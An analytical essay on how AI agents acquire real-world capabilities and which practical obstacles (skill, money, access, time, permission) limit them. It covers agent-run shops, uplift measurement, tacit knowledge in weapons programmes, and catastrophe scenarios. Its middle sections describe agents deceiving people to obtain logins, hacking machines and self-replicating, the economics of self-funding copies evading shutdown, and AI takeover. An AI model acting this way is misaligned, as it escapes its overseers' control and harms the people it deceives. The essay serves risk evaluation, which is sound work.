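# How AI agents acquire real-world capabilities, and which practical obstacles limit them

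## What counts as a real-world capability, and what an obstacle is

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal over many steps. Businesses use agents to write software and answer customers, and a few experimenters have put them in charge of shops. To achieve anything outside the computer, an agent needs something besides the model, such as a bank account, a signature or a person to do physical work, so it may be able to describe exactly how to do a job and still be unable to do it.

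People disagree about whether practical obstacles would stop a capable AI system, slow it, or barely affect it. Some think a capable enough system would get money, helpers and permission much as it gets facts, with little difficulty. Others think the obstacles would hold up even a brilliant system for years, and so protect against the worst things it might attempt or help someone else attempt. The answer probably differs from one obstacle to the next, and the question is hard to discuss while "capability" can mean anything from passing an exam to opening a restaurant.

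### From model to agent

A model is a program that takes an input and produces an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the *system* that a developer builds around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, web access and other parts. If asked to pay a bill, a language model on its own will only produce text about paying bills.

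A tool is a function the model can call, either to gather information (read an email) or to change something (make a bank transfer). *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents do with their tools, describes how an agent uses them in a loop. A control program, the *harness*, sends the model the task and a record of everything so far. The model outputs a tool call. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the record and sends the task and record back to the model. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete. A user can therefore ask for "the bank transfer that I emailed Alice about", and the agent has to find the email, read the amount and call the bank transfer tool.

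An agent's reach depends on its tools. In an example from *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a model can explain an investment strategy, but an agent with the right tools can place the trades. The agent also needs permission to use those tools. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rightly counts permissions as part of an agent's reach, because an agent with a banking tool but no login can't move money.

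In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) represent a system as $S = (M, H, E, U)$, where $M$ is the model, $H$ the harness, $E$ the environment in which the system acts, and $U$ the user or institution that grants it authority. Each part can be strong while the others are weak, so a model may reason well but have no authority to act, or reason poorly and hold broad credentials. Even a score on a coding test depends on more than the model. Zhu and Cai cite experiments in which redesigned commands materially changed an agent's results while the model stayed the same.

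### Fitting a kitchen

Suppose somebody asks an agent to turn an empty shop unit into a small café with a working kitchen, and the agent's reasoning is sound.

An agent can put the trades in the right order for a kitchen renovation, give the clearance above a hob and list the forms to send to the council. This is knowledge of the work, and agents already show a good deal of it. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that hands small businesses to agents as an experiment, gave an agent nicknamed Mona a café in Stockholm. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona turned the lease into an ordered list of tasks that included the food business registration, the landlord's approvals and the deadline for a $13,000 deposit.

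When someone hangs a cabinet door, a hinge screw may tighten and then suddenly turn too easily because the thread has torn out of the chipboard. An experienced fitter feels this in the wrist and stops. Reading a description doesn't teach anyone to feel it. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, which people use without having put it into words, and perhaps couldn't. An agent that works through a screen gets no signal from the screw, and giving it a robot arm helps less than one might hope. Bengio and colleagues reported that, as of February 2026, the best robot models could follow an instruction like "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar but controlled room, yet still did badly with odd-shaped objects and unexpected events.

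Doing a job in the real world takes means as well as skill. A skilled kitchen fitter still needs a drill, cabinets, a van and a key to the door. An AI agent running a café would need someone else to be the tenant, because a landlord lets to a person or a company and the agent is neither. It is also possible to have the means without the skill, as when a landlord owns every tool in the building but can't hang a door.

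Finally there is the result, a kitchen that passes inspection by the date in the lease. One kitchen passing doesn't show that the next will. Zhu and Cai point out that if an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt and its errors are independent, it succeeds $k$ times in a row with probability $p^k$. They cite τ-bench, a test of agents on airline and retail customer service, where agents succeeded on every repeated attempt much less often than on a single one.

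The same arithmetic applies to a single job with many steps. If a kitchen takes twenty steps and each goes right 95% of the time, all twenty go right only about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). Real fitters do much better than that, mainly because they notice mistakes. Suppose they catch nine in ten of their errors and get one more try at each. Then a step comes out right with probability

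$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.993,$$

and the whole job with probability of about 86%. Most of the reliability comes from noticing, and noticing is where the wrist comes in. (The independence assumption is a rough one. An agent that has misunderstood the job will tend to fail the second try as well.)

A *real-world capability* is the ability to bring about a result outside the computer, reliably and with the means actually available. This is narrower than the usual sense. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". For a real-world capability, those conditions are the ones the agent faces in use, including obstacles such as an empty bank account or a locked door. Tests usually provide better conditions, which is part of the reason systems tend to do well in controlled tests and worse in use.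 Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap.

### Five kinds of obstacle

An *obstacle* is anything other than a lack of reasoning ability that prevents or slows such a result. Good reasoning can still get round an obstacle. For example, if the café can't find a licensed gas fitter, a good planner can buy induction hobs, which don't need one. Much of the dispute is about how often such workarounds are available.

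The obstacles in the café sort into five kinds, and it matters a great deal whether the agent has people to help it.

| Obstacle | In the kitchen | Agent alone | Agent with human helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised skill | Feeling that a screw has stripped | Stops the job | A fitter supplies it, if the agent can tell a good fitter from a bad one |
| Physical access | Hands, a drill, a key to the door | Stops the job | Helpers supply it for a wage |
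| Money and legal standing | The deposit, the lease, liability for a leak | Stops the lease; a funded account may cover purchases | A person or company signs and answers for it |
| Experimental time | Plaster drying; running the taps to see which joint leaks | Delays the job | Delays it almost as much |
| Permission | The landlord's consent, the inspector's certificate | Delays the job, or stops it where only a licensed person may apply | Usually delays it |

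Experimental time stands out among the obstacles because adding people does little to shorten it. When renovating a kitchen, for example, hiring more plasterers doesn't make a wall dry faster. A planner can choose a quicker-drying product or do other work in the meantime, but can learn some things about the kitchen only by turning on the water and waiting.

Whether an obstacle stops a job or delays it depends partly on who is waiting. A six-week wait for an inspection inconveniences an owner with savings but ends the project for one whose lease expires in a month. Delays also affect AI differently from most technologies because the models change so quickly. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) contrasts models and prompts, which developers revise within days or weeks, with robots, vehicles and medical devices, which stay in certified service for years or decades.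 A two-year approval process can outlast the model that entered it, which stops that model but only delays the person who wants the job done.

Some obstacles, such as identity checks, licence requirements and inspections, exist because people put them there on purpose. These are *built obstacles*. A government can tighten or abolish an inspection, but it can't change how slowly plaster dries. Built obstacles are also missing wherever nobody thought to create them. For example, Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a blog on AI, quotes Andon Labs's account of how Mona got a permit for outdoor seating in Stockholm. The police service that handles such permits online didn't require BankID, the electronic identity that Swedes use to sign in to banks and public offices, so Mona, a program with no legal identity, could apply. Its first application included a sketch of the street outside the café,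 which it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. The permit was delayed because Mona couldn't see the street and a human reviewer caught the resulting mistake.

### Why removing one obstacle may change nothing

Say the café goes well and the agent starts fitting kitchens for other people. Each month it has money for ten kitchens and fitters for four, and the local inspector has time to visit two. It completes

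$$\min(10, 4, 2) = 2$$

kitchens a month. Doubling the money leaves it at two. So does hiring more fitters, and so does swapping in a cleverer model, if all the cleverer model does is plan better. Only more inspections raise the number, and only as far as four, where the shortage of fitters takes over. The inspector's time is the *binding obstacle*: the one whose removal would improve the result, while removing the others would not.

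Taking the minimum is a simplification, because money can sometimes buy a faster inspection and close supervision can make up for a clumsy fitter. The definition also doesn't work well when several obstacles are present at once. If the agent with the empty unit has neither a lease nor anyone qualified to connect the electricity, solving only one of these problems produces no kitchen. Neither obstacle binds by itself, though together they stop the project. So when removing one obstacle in an experiment brings no improvement, this doesn't establish that the obstacle was unimportant, because another may still have been in the way.

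Both sides of the dispute may therefore misjudge how much an obstacle matters. People impressed by a model's exam results may be looking at an obstacle that never limited what agents could do. Others are reassured because agents without hands achieve little, but hiring a person at a modest wage may remove that obstacle.

### Agents with helpers, and people with agents

The businesses that people describe as run by AI are mostly cases of the second sort. For Andon Market, its shop in San Francisco, Andon Labs took on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, obtained the permits and gave the agent, Luna, a budget of $100,000, as Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports. Luna hired two full-time workers, but their legal employer is Andon Labs, according to Fortune (2026). At the Stockholm café, human baristas make the coffee while the agent oversees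 almost everything else, AP (2026) found. Because people supplied the money, legal standing and physical labour, we can learn a fair amount from these experiments about an agent's decisions but very little about whether it could have opened a shop by itself. Relying on people's legal standing also leaves questions of responsibility open. In Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH, asks who is to blame if a customer gets food poisoning.

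Helpers don't have to be the agent's owners. Zhu and Cai describe an online marketplace where an agent can post a job, accept an applicant and release the payment. But helpers may refuse or ask awkward questions, and they have to understand the agent's request, so using them removes some obstacles but creates others.

People can also help agents with work that isn't physical. *UpBench* (2025) tested three agents on real jobs from an online labour market, first alone and then with feedback from a human expert. The success rate was 11 to 14 percentage points higher with feedback, but some of that gain may have come from the agents getting a second attempt.

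The reverse comparison starts from the person. *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have, which today usually means a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring it as a ratio,

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people alone}}.$$

If two beginners in ten can fit a kitchen that passes inspection using the internet, and three in ten can when they also have an AI system, then $U = 1.5$. This ratio is easy to read but can mislead. Going from one success in a thousand to five gives $U = 5$, as does going from one in ten to five in ten, but the first adds four working kitchens per thousand beginners and the second adds 400. If nobody succeeds without the AI system, a single success with it makes the ratio infinite. A report that gives the ratio should therefore also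 give the difference between the two success rates.

Neither number means much without knowing who the people are and what they have. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift "not well defined" and recommends specifying the actor, motive and resources first. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term, partly because the word specifies neither a study's design nor the quantity it estimates. In the kitchen example, a joiner may gain little from advice because she already knows the work, and a beginner with no drill gains nothing because he lacks the tools to follow it. If the beginner had a drill, a set of cabinets and the keys to a unit, the same advice might help him a great deal. A trial that supplies all three therefore measures how much advice helps people who already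 have everything else they need, which can be far more than it helps someone who has none of it.

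## Three ways practical capability could lead to catastrophe

People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe usually have one of three scenarios in mind. A person might use an AI system to do harm they lack the skill to do alone. An AI agent might earn its own money, rent its own computers and copy itself until nobody can switch it off. Or a very large number of AI systems might act together and take control from people. They use "catastrophe" to mean deaths on the scale of a war or a pandemic, or a loss of control that people can't reverse.

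The obstacles that delayed the café matter to different degrees in all of these cases. A human attacker already has hands and a legal name. An agent has neither, but it can run on a rented server if it has a funded account. AI systems trying to overpower humanity would need to build factories or take control of existing ones.

### A person who does more harm with AI than without it

One way is through uplift to someone who wants to hurt people. A physical attack broadly has four stages: planning it, getting the materials, producing the weapon and using it. How much the AI system's knowledge adds depends on the stage.

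Planning requires almost nothing but information. A language model can explain the background, put the steps in order and save weeks of reading. It can also give wrong answers that sound confident, and a beginner would struggle to notice the errors.

A person can look up what materials to buy, but buying them takes money and a willing seller. Where sellers check their customers, better advice doesn't replace the seller's approval. These checks are a deliberate obstacle, and they work about as well as the least careful seller applies them.

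Production is mostly practical work, and much depends on noticing that something has gone wrong. An AI system can help diagnose a failure that the person can describe or photograph, but it is much less clear that it can help with one the person has missed. Researchers have begun to measure this in laboratory trials with beginners.

Use is also mostly a practical problem. Someone has to be in the right place with something that works, usually without having tested it under real conditions.

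Even where production is the binding obstacle, an attacker may be able to choose a plan that avoids it, as the café's planner did with the induction hobs. The difficulty of one stage therefore protects against plans that include it, but is little evidence that other plans would fail.

An attack also needs to work only once, so if the harm would be large enough, a trial in which nearly all beginners fail is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose 1,000 people would make a serious attempt, and each has one chance in 100,000 of succeeding. The expected number of successes is 0.01. If AI raises each person's chance to one in 1,000, the expected number rises to 1, although 99.9% of attempts still fail. A trial with 100 beginners would probably miss this change, because even at the higher rate there is about a 90% chance that none of them would succeed. These numbers are invented, and the true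 number of people willing to try may be far smaller.

For cyberattacks, the materials are a computer and a connection, production means writing software, and use happens over a network. An agent can do much of this work itself, so the person using it doesn't need to turn advice into a manual skill. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with humans at offensive cyber operations and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. It also calls for tests against active defenders, because agents have become too capable for the simpler settings that evaluators used before. That seems right, since a test without a defender who detects and blocks the intruder leaves out much of what an attacker would face.

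A person could also deliberately release an agent that spreads by itself. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes this from an agent that replicates on its own initiative, which faces additional barriers. An agent acting for itself has to find the first machine and the money that a human can provide in a deliberate release.

### An agent that pays its own way

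Today's agents run on computing power that somebody else provides, and they stop when the operator stops paying. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls them "resource-dependent" for this reason. The worry about autonomous replication, which some researchers call rogue replication, is that an agent could keep running without the operator.

In May 2023, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Google DeepMind and other researchers proposed a "self-proliferation" model, in which an AI system earns revenue, acquires resources, and copies and improves itself. It then earns more because there are more copies.

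The same year Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, used the name *autonomous replication and adaptation*, or ARA. They worked in the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. On their definition, a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

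- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its harness on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try another.

Kinniment and colleagues left escape from the developer off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful after someone had leaked or stolen the weights. The scenario can therefore start with a model already outside the developer's control, and the question is whether it could support itself from there.

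Income comes first. Say a copy earns $r$ dollars an hour and pays $c$ dollars an hour for the computer it runs on. If $r$ is below $c$, the copy runs out of money and stops. If $r$ is above $c$, it can save up for another copy. Let $K$ be the cost of setting one up. If all $N$ copies reinvest everything, the population grows at the rate

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{r-c}{K}\,N,$$

and it doubles every $K \ln 2/(r-c)$ hours.

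Small differences in hourly earnings determine whether the population of copies grows quickly, slowly or not at all. If $c = \$1$ and $K = \$100$, and each copy earns $1.50 an hour, the population doubles in just under six days, and one copy becomes a million in about four months. At $1.05 an hour, doubling takes 58 days and the same growth takes more than three years. At 95 cents, the population dies out.

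The equation assumes that $r$ stays the same however many copies there are, and this is the weakest part of the scenario. A million copies earning $1.50 an hour would take in about $13 billion a year, which has to come from somebody. If the copies sell ordinary services, they compete with companies that run similar models without having to hide. That competition pushes prices down towards the cost of computing, so $r - c$ shrinks towards zero. Crime avoids some of this competition, but banks and police would respond to crime on that scale.

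The next requirement is computing power, which money doesn't guarantee. A server company requires an account and a means of payment, and can close the account later. The largest models need several expensive processors working together, so an ordinary home computer won't run them. The last requirement, adaptation, is harder to define. Websites change, payments fail and suppliers withdraw, and an agent that can't cope with such problems will stop growing even if its original plan was profitable.

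In 2023 agents were far from being able to do this. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each twelve tasks chosen to be easier than replication itself. The agents completed only the easiest. One agent had to get a volunteer's university login through a deceptive email. It researched a different person with the same name, and later got stuck on the sign-up pages of two web hosts. Another agent had to make sure its control program would restart after a failure. It guessed the program's location wrong, and while testing its work it issued a command that would have shut the agent down if the real program had been on that machine.

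The researchers supplied the login details for most of the tasks because agents often failed to open accounts with services such as email providers. Success on those tasks would have been weaker evidence of the ability to replicate than it appeared, since opening accounts is a large part of what a self-supporting agent has to do.

AI agents can now break into computers and copy themselves across, as they did in a 2026 test by Palisade Research. Palisade then built a simulator that chains such copies together, which reached 13,000 copies in twelve hours with Anthropic's Opus model. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the researchers consider this number an upper limit, because the test machines had weak defences, the agents knew which ones to attack, and the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The test measured whether agents could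 copy themselves when told to, not whether they would do it unprompted.

The software side of ARA has advanced a lot in three years. An agent can also avoid paying for computers by using stolen ones, but only until their owners notice. To persist, it must either keep finding new victims or earn a steady income. *Self-Sovereign Agent* presents agents that sustain themselves economically as a near-term possibility. Evidence for that would have to come from agents that cover their costs, not from tests of whether agents can copy themselves.

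### Is replication a threat or a yardstick?

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) called replication in the wild one of the main reasons he is worried, because it could be a point of no return. He wanted AI safety advocates to push first for a nonproliferation treaty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly argues that once a system replicates reliably, shutting down servers no longer works as a safety measure, and the remaining copies will be those good at surviving and spreading.

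Critics of this view argue that even if agents could replicate, they would be at a disadvantage. An agent evading shutdown has to spend effort on surviving and has far less computing power than a leading developer. To remain dangerous, it would have to improve about as fast as the developers' own models. The more it earns and spends, the easier it is to find. Meanwhile, companies are giving millions of other AI systems access to sensitive work, including the development of the next models. If some of those systems have bad goals, they start from a much better position than an escaped agent. A vastly superhuman system could perhaps overcome these obstacles, but replication would not be the main worry in that case.

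On this reading, ARA is a convenient test for more dangerous capabilities, even if no replicating agent ever does much damage. A competent software engineer can easily rent a server and pay the bill, whereas the more alarming scenarios require at least expert hacking skill. An agent that can't manage the easier task probably can't manage the harder ones on its own. The test is incomplete, though, because a system that couldn't survive outside its developer's control may still do a lot of harm with the access its developer has given it.

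Much of the disagreement is about what happens if AI developers slow down. While developers are advancing quickly, fugitive agents fall behind. If governments agreed to a pause, fugitive agents could keep going, which would make the pause harder to sustain. Critics reply that governments with the political will to pause the largest developers could also cut off most of the computing power available to fugitive agents. That reply is good but not conclusive, because a few large developers with known addresses and employees are easier to supervise than many small operations spread over many countries. It is also uncertain whether governments would bother to pursue an agent that pays its bills and seems to harm nobody.

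The yardstick view looks stronger for agents of roughly human ability if AI development continues, mainly because of the income problem. Evaluators' practice fits this view fairly well. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as a capability that required safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute evaluates it as a precursor to systems evading human control. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes work on the wider risk of losing control of AI, on autonomous capabilities and on the automation of AI research, and replication is at most one part of that work.

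### Many AI systems at once

Holden Karnofsky (2022) argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems wouldn't need to be smarter than people to overpower them, because there could be so many AI systems. Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had focused on a superintelligence that out-thinks everyone. Karnofsky instead assumes systems with roughly human abilities that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that they coordinate against humanity, and doesn't explain there why they would.

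The numbers come from the difference between training a model and running it. Training costs far more, so whoever trains the first such system has enough computing power to run a great many copies. Drawing on estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky takes $10^{30}$ operations for training and $10^{14}$ operations per second for running one copy. Then

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}.$$

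The computing power used to create the system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year, a number equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. Even if each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would still be 30 million. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and they could research how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

To defeat humanity in the literal sense that Karnofsky intends, however, a population of AI remote workers would need people to act for it, property where its servers could run without interruption, and eventually robots, factories and military equipment. Karnofsky argues that even without bodies, AI systems could recruit human allies, operate robots remotely and make money through research and trading. He compares them to a huge and growing number of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying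 to bring down civilization using only the Internet. We should be worried about those humans, he argues, so we should worry about the AI systems as well.

The comparison does show that something without a body can affect the physical world, since people run companies and commit large frauds from a desk. But the people on the other planet would depend on helpers here for all physical work, and many of those helpers would stop once they understood what they were building. So the comparison makes it plausible that such a campaign could start, but finishing it would depend on how quickly the AI systems could replace the helpers with machines. The population arithmetic doesn't address that.

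Karnofsky makes a better argument elsewhere in the essay. He expects people to give AI systems most of their physical access, because doing so is profitable. Companies would put the systems into management, and perhaps into cars, robots and military drones, and little would go wrong for some time. If the systems then acted together, they would already be operating the machines. RAND, an American research institute, describes a similar scenario in which AI controls robots, drones, and the systems that run water and power supplies. In such scenarios, ordinary business reduces the obstacle of physical access without any effort by the AI systems.

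One objection is that people could still switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but he expects a large population of them to find some way to protect itself. He calls his account of how this might go speculative, and it rests on his judgement of what many capable minds could manage. Another objection is that many companies and governments would have their own AI systems, which would keep one another in check. Karnofsky answers that this doesn't help if the systems side with each other against people. That is true, but he assumes from the start that they would, and the essay gives no reason to think rival companies' systems would cooperate.

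Karnofsky thinks that if people hold back and run only a few human-level systems, the situation is in many ways more dangerous, because the world would be full of computers that one escaped AI system could fill with copies of itself. This scenario combines replication with takeover. Critics argue that an escaped system would fall behind the developers, but that argument is much weaker if the developers have stopped. Their remaining argument is that governments capable of stopping developers could also restrict the hardware.

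The same obstacle can be a nuisance in one of these cases and decisive in another, because they require different kinds of success. An attacker has to succeed only once. A self-supporting agent has to keep succeeding month after month while somebody tries to close its accounts. AI systems seeking control have to prevail against most of humanity, after people have noticed and started to resist.

| Obstacle | Person helped by AI | Agent that copies itself | Many AI systems taking control |
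|---|---|---|---|
| Practised skill | Often binding in production; matters much less in a cyberattack, where an agent can do the work | Minor, since nearly all the work is software | Needed to build and repair things, through human allies or capable robots |
| Physical access | The person has hands but needs a workspace and materials | Other people's servers are enough | Land, electricity, factories and robots, or control of those that people already run |
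| Money and legal standing | The person has a legal identity; money may limit the attempt | Probably binding: income must stay above the cost of computing, and accounts need a holder | Very large sums, with allies or companies as the legal owners |
| Experimental time | Failed attempts cost weeks or months, and a realistic rehearsal is rarely possible | Short for software, longer for finding a dependable income | Long for new factories and weapons; shorter if the systems already operate existing ones |
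| Permission | Sellers can refuse, and defenders can block access | Server companies and banks can refuse or close accounts | People may grant it in advance by relying on AI, then try to withdraw it once a conflict is open |

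## Tacit knowledge: what it is and whether AI can supply it

People who doubt that AI will help many attackers usually point to tacit knowledge, meaning skills and judgements that people can't fully explain, such as the kitchen fitter's feel for a stripped screw. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell" in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). He thought that even scientists rely on tacit knowledge.

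In a 1962 paper, Polanyi traced this to how attention works. The fitter attends to the screw by relying on the pressure in her wrist. She can describe the screw but may have no idea how much pressure she uses, and if she concentrates on her wrist, she loses the feel of the screw.

His phrase leaves open whether people can't put such knowledge into words or merely haven't. If the knowledge is merely unwritten, somebody may write it down, or a model may work it out and tell the beginner. But a better adviser won't help much if nobody can put the knowledge into words.

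### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

The sociologist Harry Collins studied tacit knowledge by tracing how physicists learned to build a new kind of gas laser (*The TEA Set*, 1974). A Canadian defence laboratory got the first one working in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The laser was not large, its equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

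Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded learned by visiting or phoning a laboratory that had one, or by sending someone to work there. Every laboratory that taught another had already built a laser. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both attempts failed.

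Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that people working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. This common mistake made the wire to the top electrode too long, and the wire's inductance (opposition to a sudden change in current) kept the laser from working. The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams don't show distances. People who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

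Written information could also make the job look harder than it was. One design included equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible, and Collins estimated that it needlessly lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both methods worked. So although outsiders may fail because the experts forgot to mention a detail, they may also succeed with a short cut the experts thought impossible.

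Collins acknowledges the study's limits. Some knowledge was missing because competing scientists withheld it. One of them said he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Collins doesn't rule out that somebody could reinvent the laser without help, and he says the field suited his argument unusually well because it was new and experimental. By the time he wrote, one journal article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it began by phoning its authors.

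A later case suggests that the problem isn't limited to new fields or to one decade. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a measurement on sapphire crystals that no one in the West managed to repeat until 1999, about twenty years after Russian scientists first made it. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

### Three kinds, and what could carry each

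Collins eventually decided that his early work had treated three different things as one. He separated them in his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* and defended the division in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could say but haven't. They may be keeping a secret, or they may not realize that the learner needs to know. Much of what the laser builders lacked was relational knowledge, apparently including the length of the wire.

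*Somatic* tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks people could in principle make this explicit too, for example by building a machine that does the same thing. That wouldn't help a learner much, since nobody learns to ride a bicycle from an equation that describes how to balance one.

*Collective* tacit knowledge comes from sharing in the life of a community. Collins's example is a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but judging how much a loaf can differ from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on what people expect of bread. Collins doesn't see how anyone could make such knowledge explicit by building on what we know now, though he adds that some genius may prove him wrong tomorrow.

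All three feel alike to learners, because they learn each by spending time with somebody who knows. The three differ more in how well other channels can replace that person.

| Kind | Text | Video | Live coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational: how long the wire may be | Works, once somebody knows that it matters | Often works even if nobody mentions it, since the camera shows the capacitor on its frame | Works, if the coach can see the bench or knows what to ask |
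| Somatic: how hard to turn the screw | Hardly works | Shows the movement but not the force | Shortens the practice without replacing it |
| Collective: whether a loaf is good enough | Gives the general rules but not the hard cases | Gives examples of good and bad loaves | Gives a verdict on each loaf, if the coach knows the community's standards |

A language model resembles the people who had all the particulars and had never built a laser. That is a bad sign, but Collins reports only two such cases, and a model differs from those people in useful ways. It has read what many builders wrote, and it is available when the beginner is standing in front of a laser that doesn't work. A photograph of the bench might be enough for it to notice the long wire. The effect of a long wire is ordinary physics, so a model that had never read about this laser could have suggested it. (So could the physicists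 who built the failing lasers, and many of them apparently didn't think of it.)

AI therefore has the best chance of supplying relational knowledge, but a model can't pass on what nobody has noticed. One of the Canadian scientists recognised, only because of his previous experience, that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer. Everybody at the time thought the transformer was insignificant, so no document could have mentioned its importance.

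A model watching through a camera could tell the learner that the angle is wrong, but the learner would still have to practise to gain the somatic knowledge. How much collective knowledge matters depends on the task. Someone selling bread must satisfy customers, whereas someone building a laser for private use only needs it to work.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

These ideas reached weapons policy in the 1990s. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that people could uninvent nuclear weapons in an important, though qualified, sense. Designing a bomb takes judgement that exists in people, not in documents. If design stopped and the designers died without training successors, anyone who wanted a bomb would have to do something like inventing it again, even though the physics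 would still be in textbooks.

In interviews, designers at the two American weapons laboratories insisted that their simulation programs, some a million lines long, didn't remove the need for human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers.

The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) presents the historical part of the argument. Physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project expected the bomb to be simple to build once they had enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the design laboratory at Los Alamos because the task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it and took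 four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project.

How much of this delay came from missing know-how is unclear. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. Its designers could have had every skill at Los Alamos and still had to wait for the plutonium. Pakistan offers clearer evidence, if the news reports are right. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, China reportedly gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, but this seems to have done very little to speed up Pakistan's development of its own.

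Dennis also describes the Livermore laboratory, which the United States set up in 1952. Although its designers could read everything that Los Alamos had written, their first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to bring down the tower that held the device. But Livermore was trying new designs and materials, so its failures are weaker evidence about copying existing ones.

All of these programmes eventually produced working weapons. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme, though it will cause more early failures, higher costs and delays. He adds that know-how doesn't always stay tacit. PCR, a method of copying DNA, at first required a technician with "golden hands" in every laboratory, but laboratories now buy a machine to do it. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves don't rule out that someone willing to take short cuts could build a crude nuclear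 device reasonably quickly. Uninvention would therefore delay new weapons, probably sophisticated ones more than crude ones. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside changes to its materials and institutions.

### What limited biological weapons programmes

Since the 1980s people have predicted that each new biotechnology would make expertise unnecessary for biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that the predictions about AI repeat this mistake. In her view, the main problems for past programmes were usually building up know-how, fitting the stages of the work together and adapting other people's methods to their own sites, rather than getting access to technology.

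Her main example is the Soviet transfer of an anthrax weapon from the institute in Russia that designed it to a production plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff had extensive protocols and samples but couldn't produce the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the plant took three more years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. The whole transfer took five years.

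This example supports her argument less directly than it first seems to. The natural reading is that the three years of adaptation fall within the five, and so came after the designers had begun helping in person. If so, an AI system as good as those designers, available from the first day, could have saved about two years, but not the three spent on experiments at the site. AI advice might therefore have removed a fair amount of the tacit-knowledge problem at Stepnogorsk and still left most of the delay. But Stepnogorsk was a state plant with a large production task, and a person attempting something smaller might need fewer experiments.

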